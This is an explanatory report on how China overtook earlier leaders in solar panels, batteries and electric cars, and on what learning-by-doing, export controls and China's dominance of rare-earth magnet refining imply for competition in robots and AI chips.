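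### Batteries

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and Japanese and then South Korean companies led the industry for about two decades. Most of their car batteries used nickel and cobalt. Researchers at the University of Texas had developed a cheaper and safer kind, lithium iron phosphate (LFP), in the 1990s. The patent holders let Chinese companies make LFP without paying a fee as long as they sold it only in China, so those companies had years of practice with it before the main patents ran out in 2022. LFP now accounts for 57% of the battery capacity in new electric cars (황, 2026, *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%*).

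The two largest Chinese battery makers both have their origins in phone batteries. BYD began by making them, and CATL, founded in 2011, grew out of a Japanese-owned company that made them. In 2017, CATL passed Panasonic to become the largest supplier of car batteries.

Protection from foreign competition helped Chinese battery makers. From about 2016 to 2019, a carmaker could get Chinese subsidies for an electric car only if the battery was made in China by an approved company. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, says this rule let CATL and BYD expand quickly, and that the experience they gained reduced the cost of their batteries faster than Panasonic and Samsung reduced theirs.

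The brief summarizes *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from 13 countries with 95% of the world's electric car sales. The study was designed to separate learning by doing (the fall in cost that comes with accumulated production) from other reasons batteries became cheaper, such as larger factories, cheaper materials and technical progress across the industry. Its current version estimates a learning rate of 9.2%, meaning that a company's costs fall by about 9% each time its total past production doubles.

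At that rate, a company with eight times its rival's experience would have costs about 25% lower, which is a large advantage in a business with thin profits. But learning by doing explains only part of the fall in battery costs, which have dropped by over 90% in a decade. A company would need 24 doublings of its production, a 16-million-fold increase, to cut costs that much through its own experience alone.

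Learning by doing made subsidies much more effective, because each extra car sold made the next battery cheaper. Subsidies alone would have raised world electric car sales by 30%, but subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, according to a University of Chicago summary.

The success of the rule requiring Chinese batteries also depended on timing. Barwick and colleagues found that the rule helped Chinese suppliers but hurt consumers and foreign suppliers, and that it would have made China worse off if introduced five years later. One likely reason is that a company doubles its experience faster when it is new than when it is established.

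The table gives shares of the battery capacity in new electric and hybrid cars from January to October 2026. The figures come from the research firm SNE Research, as reported in Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026).

| Supplier | Share of world total | Change from a year earlier, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CATL (China) | 38.4% | +0.6 |
| BYD (China) | 15.6% | −1.3 |
| Five other Chinese companies in the top ten | 19.6% | +3.9 |
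| Three South Korean companies | 12.0% | −4.0 |
| Panasonic (Japan) | 3.5% | −0.6 |
| Others | 10.9% | +1.4 |

Part of China's share comes from its home market, since cars sold in China used 57% of these batteries. The Korean companies and Panasonic may still supply as much as 36% of the market outside China, but their share there is falling too. North America, where the Korean companies sell many of their batteries, used 21% less battery capacity than a year earlier.

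### Electric cars

Western and Japanese carmakers had been improving gasoline engines for a century, and Chinese companies never caught up, even after years of joint ventures with Volkswagen and General Motors. An electric car has no engine and usually no gearbox, so most of that skill stopped mattering. *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (internal combustion engine) calls this an architectural revolution, in which a new basic design favors newcomers over companies that are good at the old one.

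Established carmakers could have switched to electric cars early, and some did. Nissan began selling the Leaf in 2010, two years before the newcomer Tesla began selling the Model S. But *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, by Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, found that most companies in the car industry keep inventing in the field they already know. Money can change this to some extent. When carmakers and battery makers received 10% more in incentives for electric cars, they produced about 4% more electric-car inventions.

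China became the largest market for electric cars in 2015 and made more than 70% of the world's electric cars by 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2025 BYD passed Tesla as the largest seller of fully electric cars. Buyers in China registered about 11 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2024, according to *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026). That is more than all the vehicles American factories build in a year.

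### What China did each time

China started with technology that others had developed. Solar companies bought their production lines, battery makers used a chemistry from Texas, and carmakers learned from foreign partners. The suppliers were often already in China, because a country that makes phones also makes batteries, motors and electronics.

Many companies then competed. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues counted 1,718 that made solar panels in China at some point between 2004 and 2021. A solar company produced more when others in its city or province came up with new ideas, so even a company that later failed could help others nearby. Local officials encouraged new companies because their promotions depended partly on economic growth and each wanted a solar company. The central government later provided customers and credit, including credit lines of billions of dollars for solar companies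 after 2009.

Xing, Liu and Zhang similarly argue that neither competition nor government support alone explains the rise of Chinese electric cars. Their argument also fits solar panels and batteries. Subsidies might have kept bad companies alive if they hadn't had to compete, but without subsidies, companies might not have survived long enough to become good.

### What it cost

Many of the companies lost their investors' money. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues mention Suntech and LDK Solar as examples of close cooperation between companies and city governments, and both later collapsed. Suntech had been the world's largest panel maker, but its main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. WM Motor, once a leading electric car startup, filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

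The survivors have kept cutting prices. Makers of polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels, produced so much that prices collapsed and their debts mounted. By 2025 the government was working with the largest of them on a plan to buy and close the least efficient plants. Even BYD is struggling in China, where its sales of electric cars fell by about 30% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *China’s battery giants* (Smajic, 2026).

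These losses hurt shareholders and lenders more than they hurt industrial strength, because the machines and trained workers usually remain after a bankruptcy. When Suntech went bankrupt, another company bought its factories and went on making panels in them.

### Whether robots and AI chips would follow the same pattern

China now leads in robots, and America leads in AI chips. If the conditions that helped China overtake the first movers still hold, either country could overtake the other in the industry where it is the late entrant.

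A US Department of Energy report attributed China's success in solar to a "unique, complex and interdependent set of circumstances" that was unlikely to recur, according to Scientific American's *Why China Is Dominating the Solar Industry*. China then had similar success in batteries and electric cars, so the circumstances were less unusual than the department thought.

Buyers can easily switch solar panel suppliers because they mostly care about the price per watt, so a new company with a certified product can win customers immediately. Switching robot suppliers is harder because the owner has to set up and train the robots for each job. Switching AI chip suppliers is harder still, since software written for one company's chips often needs rewriting for another's. Robot parts such as motors and gears are more like solar panels, but a newcomer has to compete on price, and American companies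 have high costs.

America can buy most of the equipment for making robots from Japan and Germany. Chinese companies were able to order production lines for solar panels, but they cannot do the same for advanced chips because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Foreign markets are also less open than they were. Germany bought Chinese panels for years before Europe imposed tariffs, whereas the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024, before Chinese companies had sold many there. Similar protection for robots would give American companies some time to learn. But the American robot market is much smaller than China's, so they would gain experience more slowly than Chinese companies with the same protection. The battery study also suggests that protection can backfire if it comes a few years too late. Foreign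 customers would matter less in an industrial explosion, when a country's own factories could use every robot it made.

Speed may be the most important difference. CATL's six years were unusually quick for an ordinary industry, but an economy growing at 0.59 a year would double five times in that period. AI might help a late entrant catch up by speeding up design and training, though the leader could use AI too.

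### China's limits on exporting what it knows

China bought much of the technology it used to overtake others, and it is now making its own harder to buy. In July 2025 the government began to require licenses for exporting certain methods of making LFP battery materials and extracting lithium. According to Caixin Global's *China tightens export rules to protect its lead in lithium battery tech* (2025), the rules cover the technology but not finished batteries. Foreigners can therefore still buy Chinese batteries but may not be able to learn how to make them. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), from Georgetown University's CSET, interprets the change as a sign that China is confident of leading the world in these technologies.

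China's restrictions on battery technology make it harder for Europe to copy China's approach. European officials want Chinese companies to build battery plants there and share their skills with local partners, just as China once required of foreign carmakers. MERICS's *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe's hopes of absorbing battery tech* suggests working with South Korean companies instead. It also describes the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, which relied heavily on Chinese equipment, struggled to keep its production lines running and filed for bankruptcy in early 2025. No one has shown that the Chinese suppliers were to blame, and Northvolt may have lacked the skill to use the machines.

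In October 2025 China announced broader export controls, which also covered high-energy batteries, battery materials and the equipment for making them (Thomson Reuters, *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*). It suspended them after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and has extended the suspension until January 10, 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). China evidently also uses these controls to bargain, and may give some of them up for a good enough trade deal.

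China may restrict exports of solar technology next. Draft controls published in October 2026 would ban exports of the methods for making some thin wafers and the newest types of solar cell, and restrict exports of several other methods. AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026) reports that the limits could threaten plans by Tesla and others to make more panels in the United States, and that China has already curbed exports of solar manufacturing technology to India. The same draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some methods of designing AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

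China has moved to control robot exports much earlier in the industry's growth. From December 29, 2026, exporters will need licenses for certain legged robots, powerful joints, software and technologies, including those for dexterous hands. The official reason, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), is that armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. But the details in TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggest that protecting know-how is at least as important a reason. The hardware rules leave out most two-legged machines, so China can probably keep selling ordinary humanoids, but the software rules cover every type of legged robot and include systems that collect training data.

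The ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements, so the effect depends on how many it turns down. Under a strict policy, American companies could still buy parts and machines in Japan, Germany and South Korea, but they could not learn from the most experienced companies the way Chinese solar and car companies once could.

America could also catch up in robots as China did in cars, by moving to a new design that makes the leader's skills less useful. Better control software alone would not do this, because robots would still need the motors, gears and screws that Chinese companies make cheaply. A joint that worked well without precision gears might, especially if American companies designed it and could make it at home.

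## Whether hardware feedback loops favor incumbents or late entrants

Unlike a solar panel, a chip or a robot might do a lot to help its maker build the next one. More chips can run more AI, more robots can do more physical work, and a country could use both to make more and better chips and robots. This hardware feedback loop tends to preserve a lead, so it should help America in chips and China in robots. Late entrants have often overtaken leaders in ordinary industries, but some of the reasons they succeeded would disappear if robots did the work. Much would then depend on whether a late entrant could copy the leader's technology before the loop had doubled output several times.

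### What the loop does to a lead

If robots multiply at the same rate in two countries, the loop alone keeps the leader ahead but doesn't increase the ratio between them.

The leader widens its lead if it also improves as it grows. Learning by doing lowers its costs, and larger profits pay for more research and plants. A robot maker could also use its own robots in its factories instead of waiting for customers to buy them.

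A late entrant has different advantages. It can copy a design that took the leader years to develop and buy the newest equipment, and it has no old plants to protect. If these advantages let a country with a tenth of the leader's robots increase their number by 70% a year while the leader managed 50%, it would still need about 18 years to catch up. A country that starts so far behind needs outside help, such as the foreign production lines that Chinese solar companies bought.

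### Why starting late can help

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries that industrialize late often do so faster and in a different way. He was disagreeing with Marx, who thought that an industrial country shows less developed countries their own future. Latecomers, Gerschenkron argued, borrow advanced technology, build larger plants, concentrate on capital goods and find substitutes for what they lack. Britain could rely on markets, but Germany used large banks to supply capital, and Russia, which was further behind, used the state.

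Much of this also describes China's rise. But Fishlow points out in *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003) that the theory largely leaves out the many countries that failed to develop and the groups that compete to control an interventionist state. The theory is therefore better at explaining how late entrants succeed than at predicting how often they will.

*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains the follower's advantage through the age of machines. Suppose two countries each replace a ten-year-old machine with the best one available. The leader's old machine was up to date when it was installed, so the leader gains ten years of progress. The follower's was already 20 years out of date when it was installed, so the follower gains 30. The advantage shrinks as the follower catches up.

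A country that is behind in technology can catch up only if it has what Abramovitz calls social capability, which includes technical education, experience running large companies, and banks that can finance them. The countries with the best prospects are "technologically backward but socially advanced." Abramovitz admits that no one knows how to measure social capability, which makes the theory hard to disprove. But both America and China clearly have enough of it to adopt almost any industrial technology.

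Abramovitz compared 16 countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that the less productive a country was at the start, the faster it tended to grow, with a rank correlation of −0.97 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). This is weaker evidence than it seems because all 16 were rich by the end, so the sample leaves out countries that stayed behind. The pattern also reversed between 1938 and 1950, a period that includes the Second World War. America had kept its lead for so long partly because plentiful resources and large-scale production were advantages with the technology of the time, and they would probably be advantages again in an industrial explosion.

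Rapid growth would also weaken a late entrant's advantage of having newer equipment. If the leader's stock of machines doubled every year, at least half of them would always be less than a year old. The leader would have few old plants to protect, and the late entrant's machines would be hardly any newer than the leader's.

### When a leader sensibly passes up a new technology

Leaders can also fall behind without making any obvious mistakes. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models two countries in which productivity rises with experience. The leader has much more experience and therefore pays higher wages. Then someone invents a technology that will eventually be better than the leader's existing methods but starts out worse.

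For example, suppose wages are $30 an hour in the leading country and $20 in the lagging one. With the old technology, an experienced worker in the leading country makes ten parts an hour, so each part costs $3.00 in labor. With the new technology, a worker in either country makes eight an hour at first, so each part costs $3.75 in the leading country and $2.50 in the lagging one. Companies in the leading country therefore keep the old technology, while companies in the lagging country adopt the new one, gain experience with it, and eventually overtake the leader. In the model, the lagging country adopts the new technology if the technology's starting productivity, as a share of the leader's current productivity, is higher than the lagging country's wage as a share of the leader's.

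Brezis and colleagues give four conditions for this to happen:

1. The difference in wages must be large.
2. The new technology must look unproductive at first to experienced producers.
3. Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
4. The new technology must eventually be much better.

Full automation would largely remove the first condition, because robots require no wages and cost about the same wherever they operate. A late entrant might still have cheaper energy or land, but the leader would have less reason to turn down a promising technology.

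The model also assumes that a company's experience spreads to every other company in its country but never abroad. A single company therefore has little reason to switch early and put up with a few bad years, because its rivals at home would share the benefit. It might do so if it kept most of what it learned, or if its government paid it to. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) instead models knowledge as spreading between countries, and if it spreads efficiently enough, the lead can pass back and forth between them indefinitely.

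### Windows of opportunity

Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, compared six industries: mobile phones, memory chips, cameras, steel, mid-sized jets and wine. They found 11 changes of leadership, two cases in which the leader held on, and one in which an old leader came back. Late entrants' chances, which they call windows of opportunity, usually came from a new technology, a change in demand or a government policy.

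New technology can help either late entrants or incumbents. In steel, Japanese companies quickly adopted a new Austrian furnace, and their government negotiated cheap licenses for it. American companies kept their existing methods and lost the lead around 1980. The South Korean company POSCO later bought advanced equipment cheaply during a slump, when established companies were more willing to sell it. In cameras, Japanese incumbents kept their lead when digital replaced film, because a digital single-lens reflex camera was still mostly a product they knew how to make.

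These cases help show what late entrants needed, but not how often leaders lose, because they come from a study of changes in leadership. The winners usually bought, licensed or adapted technology that others had developed, and they already had the skill to use it.

In memory chips, the lead passed from America to Japan in 1982 and to South Korea in 1993. South Korean companies still held it more than 20 years later. According to Lee and Malerba, they were hard to displace partly because memory chips had become less uniform and partly because a company that made two kinds of memory could make both more cheaply.

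### How much learning stays with the company

An early start is worth little if competitors learn as much from a company's production as the company itself does. Chipmaking is a good place to measure this because experience matters so much. As many as 90% of a new chip's early copies can be faulty, compared with under 10% once the maker has enough practice.

Two studies estimated how much a chipmaker's costs fall as it gains experience, counting its own past output in full and giving other makers' output less weight. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covered seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) covered other kinds of chips from 2004 to 2019, using the prices American and foreign chip designers paid the factories that made their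 chips.

| | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost when experience doubles | 20% | 22% |
| Value of a maker's own output compared with a foreign maker's | 3 times | 7 times |
| Does experience with one chip help with others? | Weakly, in two generations of seven | Yes |

A company learns much more from a chip it makes itself than from one made abroad. But the rest of the world makes so many more chips that the company can still learn more in total from foreign production. Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. That contradicts the assumption that learning stays within a country, at least for memory chips in the period they studied.

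A newcomer benefits the most when makers can learn from each other. Suppose the leading maker has produced a million wafers of one type and a newcomer has produced 50,000. The estimates of Goldberg and colleagues imply that, all else equal, the newcomer's costs would be about 1.8 times the leader's. If the newcomer could learn nothing from the leader, its costs would be about 2.9 times the leader's.

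How much manufacturers learn from those in other countries is uncertain, because the study inferred it mainly from prices. Newcomers charged less than the first makers had initially charged, which suggests that the newcomers had learned from them. Early government subsidies could also explain the lower prices, though the pattern appeared in several countries and technologies.

The studies disagree about whether experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found little sign of it, and noted that seven companies entered the market for one new generation of memory chips while five left. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber 1998) found that it was pervasive in another kind of memory chip. In the newer data, producing a different chip in the same factory adds a little under a fifth as much experience as producing the same chip. That gives incumbents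 a moderate advantage each time the technology changes.

Learning may not depend entirely on production volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that costs fell because engineers deliberately worked to find and fix problems, and that some of the knowledge was lost when a process moved to another site. If learning depends partly on such work, a late entrant with much better AI might learn more from each wafer.

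### Advanced chips, where the incumbents have held on

China has had less success in advanced chips than in solar panels or batteries, and lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason. Goldberg and colleagues found that China subsidized chipmaking about as heavily as other countries, relative to the size of its market. They also found no country except the United States that had built a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology. Taiwan and South Korea were American allies and could get that technology more easily than China could.

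Know-how in the chip industry probably spreads through shared suppliers and customers. If TSMC and ASML improve a process together, ASML may use what it learned to help its next customer. A government can stop much of this by banning equipment sales. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

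Without EUV, a chipmaker has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds another chance of a flaw. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used this method in 2023 to make the main chip for a Huawei phone. Its process was roughly comparable to one that TSMC had introduced about five years earlier, in 2018.

Huawei is also the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips. In June 2025 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that it could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, well above the official's maximum. Even if Huawei met its 2026 target, China would probably still add far less computing power than America that year.

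China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Running many such machines reliably day and night would be much harder than making a few chips.

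### Do export controls delay China or build its industry?

The argument that export controls delay China follows from the evidence on learning. Chinese chipmakers lose access to the best machines and to what they would learn by using them. Their costs stay higher, so they make fewer chips, gain less experience and have less computing power for the AI that might help them catch up.

On the other reading, export controls give Chinese companies customers they could not otherwise have won. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Chinese toolmakers also get orders that would have gone to ASML or its American counterparts. China's own rules on car batteries once protected CATL in a similar way.

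A 1986 trade deal, in which the United States pressed Japan to limit its sales of cheap memory chips, is a partial precedent. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of chips, the deal had the same effect as raising Japanese costs by about 25%. According to Lee and Malerba, it also made room for South Korean companies, which took the lead seven years later. But the South Korean companies could buy the world's best chipmaking equipment, which Chinese companies can't do.

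Banning chip sales to China increases demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei can sell more only if it can make more. While SMIC's capacity limits its output, Huawei could probably sell nearly everything it makes even without the ban, though the ban may still bring it higher prices and more loyal customers. Banning sales of chipmaking machines limits Huawei's output directly. It also gives China a strong reason to develop its own machines, and that incentive may matter more in the long run.

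Export controls probably slow China for the first several years and may strengthen its industry after that. The delay would matter more if an industrial explosion began by 2030 than if it began in the 2040s, when China might have a complete chip industry that no foreign government could cut off.

### Whether copying is faster than doubling

Suppose a late entrant takes some time to copy a technology, then starts at the same size as the leader did and grows at the same rate. The table shows how much larger the leader's output would be than the entrant's.

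| Time for output to double | Copying takes 6 months | Copying takes 2 years | Copying takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 times | 1.15 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |

In an ordinary industry, a late entrant can take five years to copy a product and still compete. If output doubled every year, the same delay would leave it too far behind to compete unless it could start much larger or grow faster. If growth accelerated, the leader's advantage would be even greater.

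AI might speed up copying too. If it halved both the copying time and the doubling time, the ratio between them would stay the same. Copying would probably speed up most where the late entrant lacked a design or software, and least where it lacked a machine that it could not buy and had to perfect by trial and error.

Fast growth would also reduce the value of experience from before the loop began. A company that had made a million robots would have a big advantage over one that had made none, but if each then made ten million more, their total experience would differ by only a tenth. The incumbent's lead would therefore last only if it also grew faster after the loop began, or kept others from starting.

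Late entrants do best when growth is slow, when leaders sell their equipment, and when a new design makes old experience useless. Of these conditions, only slow growth helps China in chips, and an industrial explosion would end it. America is in a better position as a late entrant in robots because it can still buy most of the equipment it needs from its allies, but it would have to catch up while China was also expanding.

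## Control of mineral refining and magnets

America's allies can supply most of the parts of a robot, but few of the magnets in its motors. China makes 94% of the world's strongest permanent magnets and refines almost all of the two metals that keep them working when hot. If China withheld the magnets and the metals, it could hold back an American robot industry until other countries had built enough refineries and magnet plants, which would probably take several years. China tried something similar against Japan in 2010 and gained little. But a delay that Japan could tolerate might be decisive for the United States if China were doubling its output every year.

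### From ore to magnet

The strongest magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to be worth mining. Miners crush the ore and collect the useful minerals, which a chemical plant dissolves into a solution containing many of the 17 metals.

Separating the rare earth metals from one another is the hardest step. They are so alike that no single reaction can isolate one. A refinery mixes a solution of the metals with a solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbor, and repeats this in hundreds of tanks until each metal is pure. Each metal leaves the refinery as an oxide powder. Other plants turn the oxide into metal, melt it with iron and boron to make an alloy, and grind the alloy into a finer powder. The magnet maker lines up the grains in a magnetic field, presses them into shape and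 bakes them.

China's share is larger at the later stages. Most of the figures below come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), mainly from *Rare Earth Elements* (2026). The mining share comes from *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) by BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. The figure for dysprosium and terbium, the two heat-resisting metals, comes from Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026).

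| Stage | China's share of the world total | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves in the ground | 49% | 2026 |
| Mining | 59% | 2025 |
| Refining of the four magnet metals | 85% | 2025 |
| Refining of dysprosium and terbium | over 99% | recent years |
| Finished magnets | 94% | 2024 |

Brazil, India and Australia also have large reserves, so no country could control the whole supply of ore. But a new mine is of little help to a country that has to send the ore to China for refining. According to the IEA, mines outside China could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes of magnet metals a year by 2035, but planned refineries outside China could process less than 40,000 tonnes, and planned metal, alloy and magnet plants only about 18,000.

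Few companies want to build the missing plants outside China, because costs are higher there. The IEA estimates that a mineral refinery outside China costs 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Rare-earth ores often contain radioactive thorium, which makes the waste expensive to handle. Only one supplier outside China makes the machines for a key process that improves a magnet's performance, and its machines reportedly cost over ten times as much as Chinese ones.

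China's control over other minerals also comes mainly from refining. It refines 94% of the world's battery-grade graphite, 74% of the lithium and over 90% of the gallium, which is used in radar and some fast chips. Germanium, used in fiber optics, is a by-product of zinc and coal, so producers can't easily make more when the price rises. After China restricted exports, germanium cost almost three times as much in Europe as in China, and gallium about five times as much.

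### What the magnets do in a motor

In a typical robot motor, current in fixed coils creates a magnetic field that pulls a ring of permanent magnets around. A motor can work without permanent magnets if current also magnetizes the moving part, but it then wastes more power and is usually bulkier. Motors with rare-earth magnets use 20% to 40% less energy than ordinary ones, according to the IEA. Weight matters especially in a robot's arm, because a heavier motor in the wrist requires a stronger one in the elbow, which requires a stronger one in the shoulder.

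Neodymium, often mixed with the similar metal praseodymium, gives the magnet its strength. But when the magnet is hot, the field from the motor's own coils can permanently weaken it. A small amount of dysprosium or terbium prevents this, and the most heat-resistant grades work at up to 230°C. A robot joint that lifts heavy parts all day inside a closed housing may need such magnets.

### How China has restricted exports

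In July 2010, China cut its rare-earth export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. In September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped, though China denied imposing an embargo. World prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China dropped the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

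The next restrictions came in 2023, when China began to require export licenses for gallium, germanium and some graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China required export licenses for seven more rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car in Japan for over two weeks. According to Adamas Intelligence, China then granted more licenses and exports recovered, though European companies complained in September that only 19 of their 141 applications had succeeded.

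The known stoppages were therefore short. But they came from a licensing delay, and China could have refused the licenses altogether.

In October 2025, China added five more metals and some refining equipment to its export controls, and claimed the right to license foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese methods. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. That is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes companies could not work around the rules. In the truce that followed the Xi–Trump summit, China suspended the rules for a year. In return, the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

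China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to January 10 on November 9, 2026, a day before it was due to end, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to the American military remain illegal. The April 2025 licensing rules were never part of the truce, so exporters still need permission to sell dysprosium and terbium abroad.

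China tightened some restrictions during the truce. In January 2026 it placed stricter controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses. In June it added ten American companies to its export control list, according to BOFIT. Two of them were MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is trying to build a supply chain there. Both companies could make the United States less dependent on China, but they may need Chinese equipment to do so.

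### Magnets for ten million robots

A humanoid robot contains 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, according to industry estimates reported by Argus Media. Adamas Intelligence puts the amount at just over three kilograms. At 3.5 kilograms each, ten million robots a year, the top of Epoch AI's plausible range for 2030, would need about 35,000 tonnes of magnets.

China made around 300,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets in 2024, according to an industry forecast in Argus Media's *Viewpoint*. If that was 94% of the world total, the rest of the world made about 19,000 tonnes. Ten million robots would need almost twice those 19,000 tonnes, but only about an eighth of China's output. Buyers including carmakers and wind turbine makers already take the magnets made outside China. Diverting a quarter of those magnets to robots would supply about 1.4 million robots.

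If the United States converted a third of its car plants and made three million humanoids a year, the robots would need 10,500 tonnes of magnets annually, about ten times what American plants could make in late 2025. Adamas Intelligence expects American capacity to reach 18,500 tonnes by 2030. That would cover the robots and the roughly 7,500 tonnes that the United States imported from China in 2024, but leave almost nothing for growth.

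Cost would not be a serious obstacle. Neodymium and praseodymium make up roughly 30% of a magnet's weight, and the US government guarantees MP Materials $110 a kilogram for them. At that price, the amount in one robot costs about $115. A tenfold price increase would add only about $1,000 to the cost of a robot, which now averages $46,000. As with other robot parts, the harder problem is building enough plants.

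Magnets matter because almost all of them come from one country, which might refuse to sell them. Under free trade, they would not be the scarcest part of a robot. World output of magnets would be enough for about 90 million humanoids a year, compared with 500,000 for precision reducers.

### Why the 2010 cutoff achieved little

China resumed shipments after Japan released the captain, though it isn't clear that the cutoff prompted his release. Japan did not give up its claim to the islands, and its factories kept running.

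One reason is that countries use very small amounts of rare earths. A single small ship could carry much of what Japan needed, so smuggling was easy. Some Chinese customs offices also enforced the cutoff less strictly than others. Japanese companies had stocks too, but many chose not to use them because they feared the shortage would get worse. One processor had a year's supply of magnet-grinding waste that it could have recycled, but its customers asked it to build up a second year's supply.

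Hitachi Metals then developed magnets with less dysprosium, and other companies redesigned products to avoid rare earths. With government help, Japan cut its total rare earth demand to 30% below the 2010 level, according to the IEA.

New supply came more slowly. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese financing, began refining in Malaysia in 2013, but the government had approved that plant in 2007. A company starting from nothing in 2010 would have taken longer. Molycorp, which owned the Californian mine that MP Materials now runs, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell.

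*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger et al., 2025) measures the response in other countries. The researchers used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. They compared industries that depended heavily on hard-to-replace rare earths with industries that didn't, before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage produced 7.4% more of these patents. In China the effect was not statistically significant.

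Exposed industries outside China also increased their exports faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could explain some of this. But the surge in patents faded after China lifted its restrictions in 2015, which suggests that the shortage was the main cause.

In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, innovation eventually offsets nearly all the harm a cutoff does to other countries. With technology held fixed, as it would be at the start of a cutoff, other countries lose a lot and China gains. The model therefore suggests that a cutoff would leave other countries little worse off after a decade but could hurt them badly in the first year or two.

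Innovation also left the world more dependent on China for magnets. China made about half of the world's strongest magnets in 2005, and its share kept growing after 2010. Once Chinese rare earths were cheap again, few companies had a reason to pay more to buy them elsewhere. The ten-year American price guarantee is meant to prevent this from happening again.

A cutoff would probably work better now than in 2010. Japan had a large magnet industry then and needed only the raw materials, but most countries today need the magnets too. China's newer rules also cover equipment and know-how, and the suspended October rules would let it pursue companies that resold its rare earths through other countries. Smugglers could still move small amounts, but they would find it much harder to supply a robot industry that needed tens of thousands of tonnes.

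### The plants now opening

Governments and investors have responded faster than they did after 2010. As of January 2026, companies outside China had magnet plants operating or planned for 2030 with a total capacity of nearly 80,000 tonnes a year, according to Adamas Intelligence. That is about four times what the world outside China made in 2024, and more than enough for ten million robots if the companies build all of it.

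In the United States, MP Materials, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth each aim to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, all with government investment. MP Materials designed its first plant, in Texas, for 1,000 tonnes and plans to start up a much larger one in 2028. In Estonia, the Canadian company Neo planned to reach 2,000 tonnes by mid-2026 and 5,000 later, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *In conversation with NEO Performance Materials CEO and President Rahim Suleman*.

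Australian companies are more important for refining. In 2025 Lynas began to separate dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, and Iluka plans to open a refinery in Western Australia in 2027 that could produce up to 17,500 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year. Japan is still the largest magnet producer after China. S&P Global (2026) reports that two Japanese companies, Proterial and Aichi Steel, are developing magnets without rare earths.

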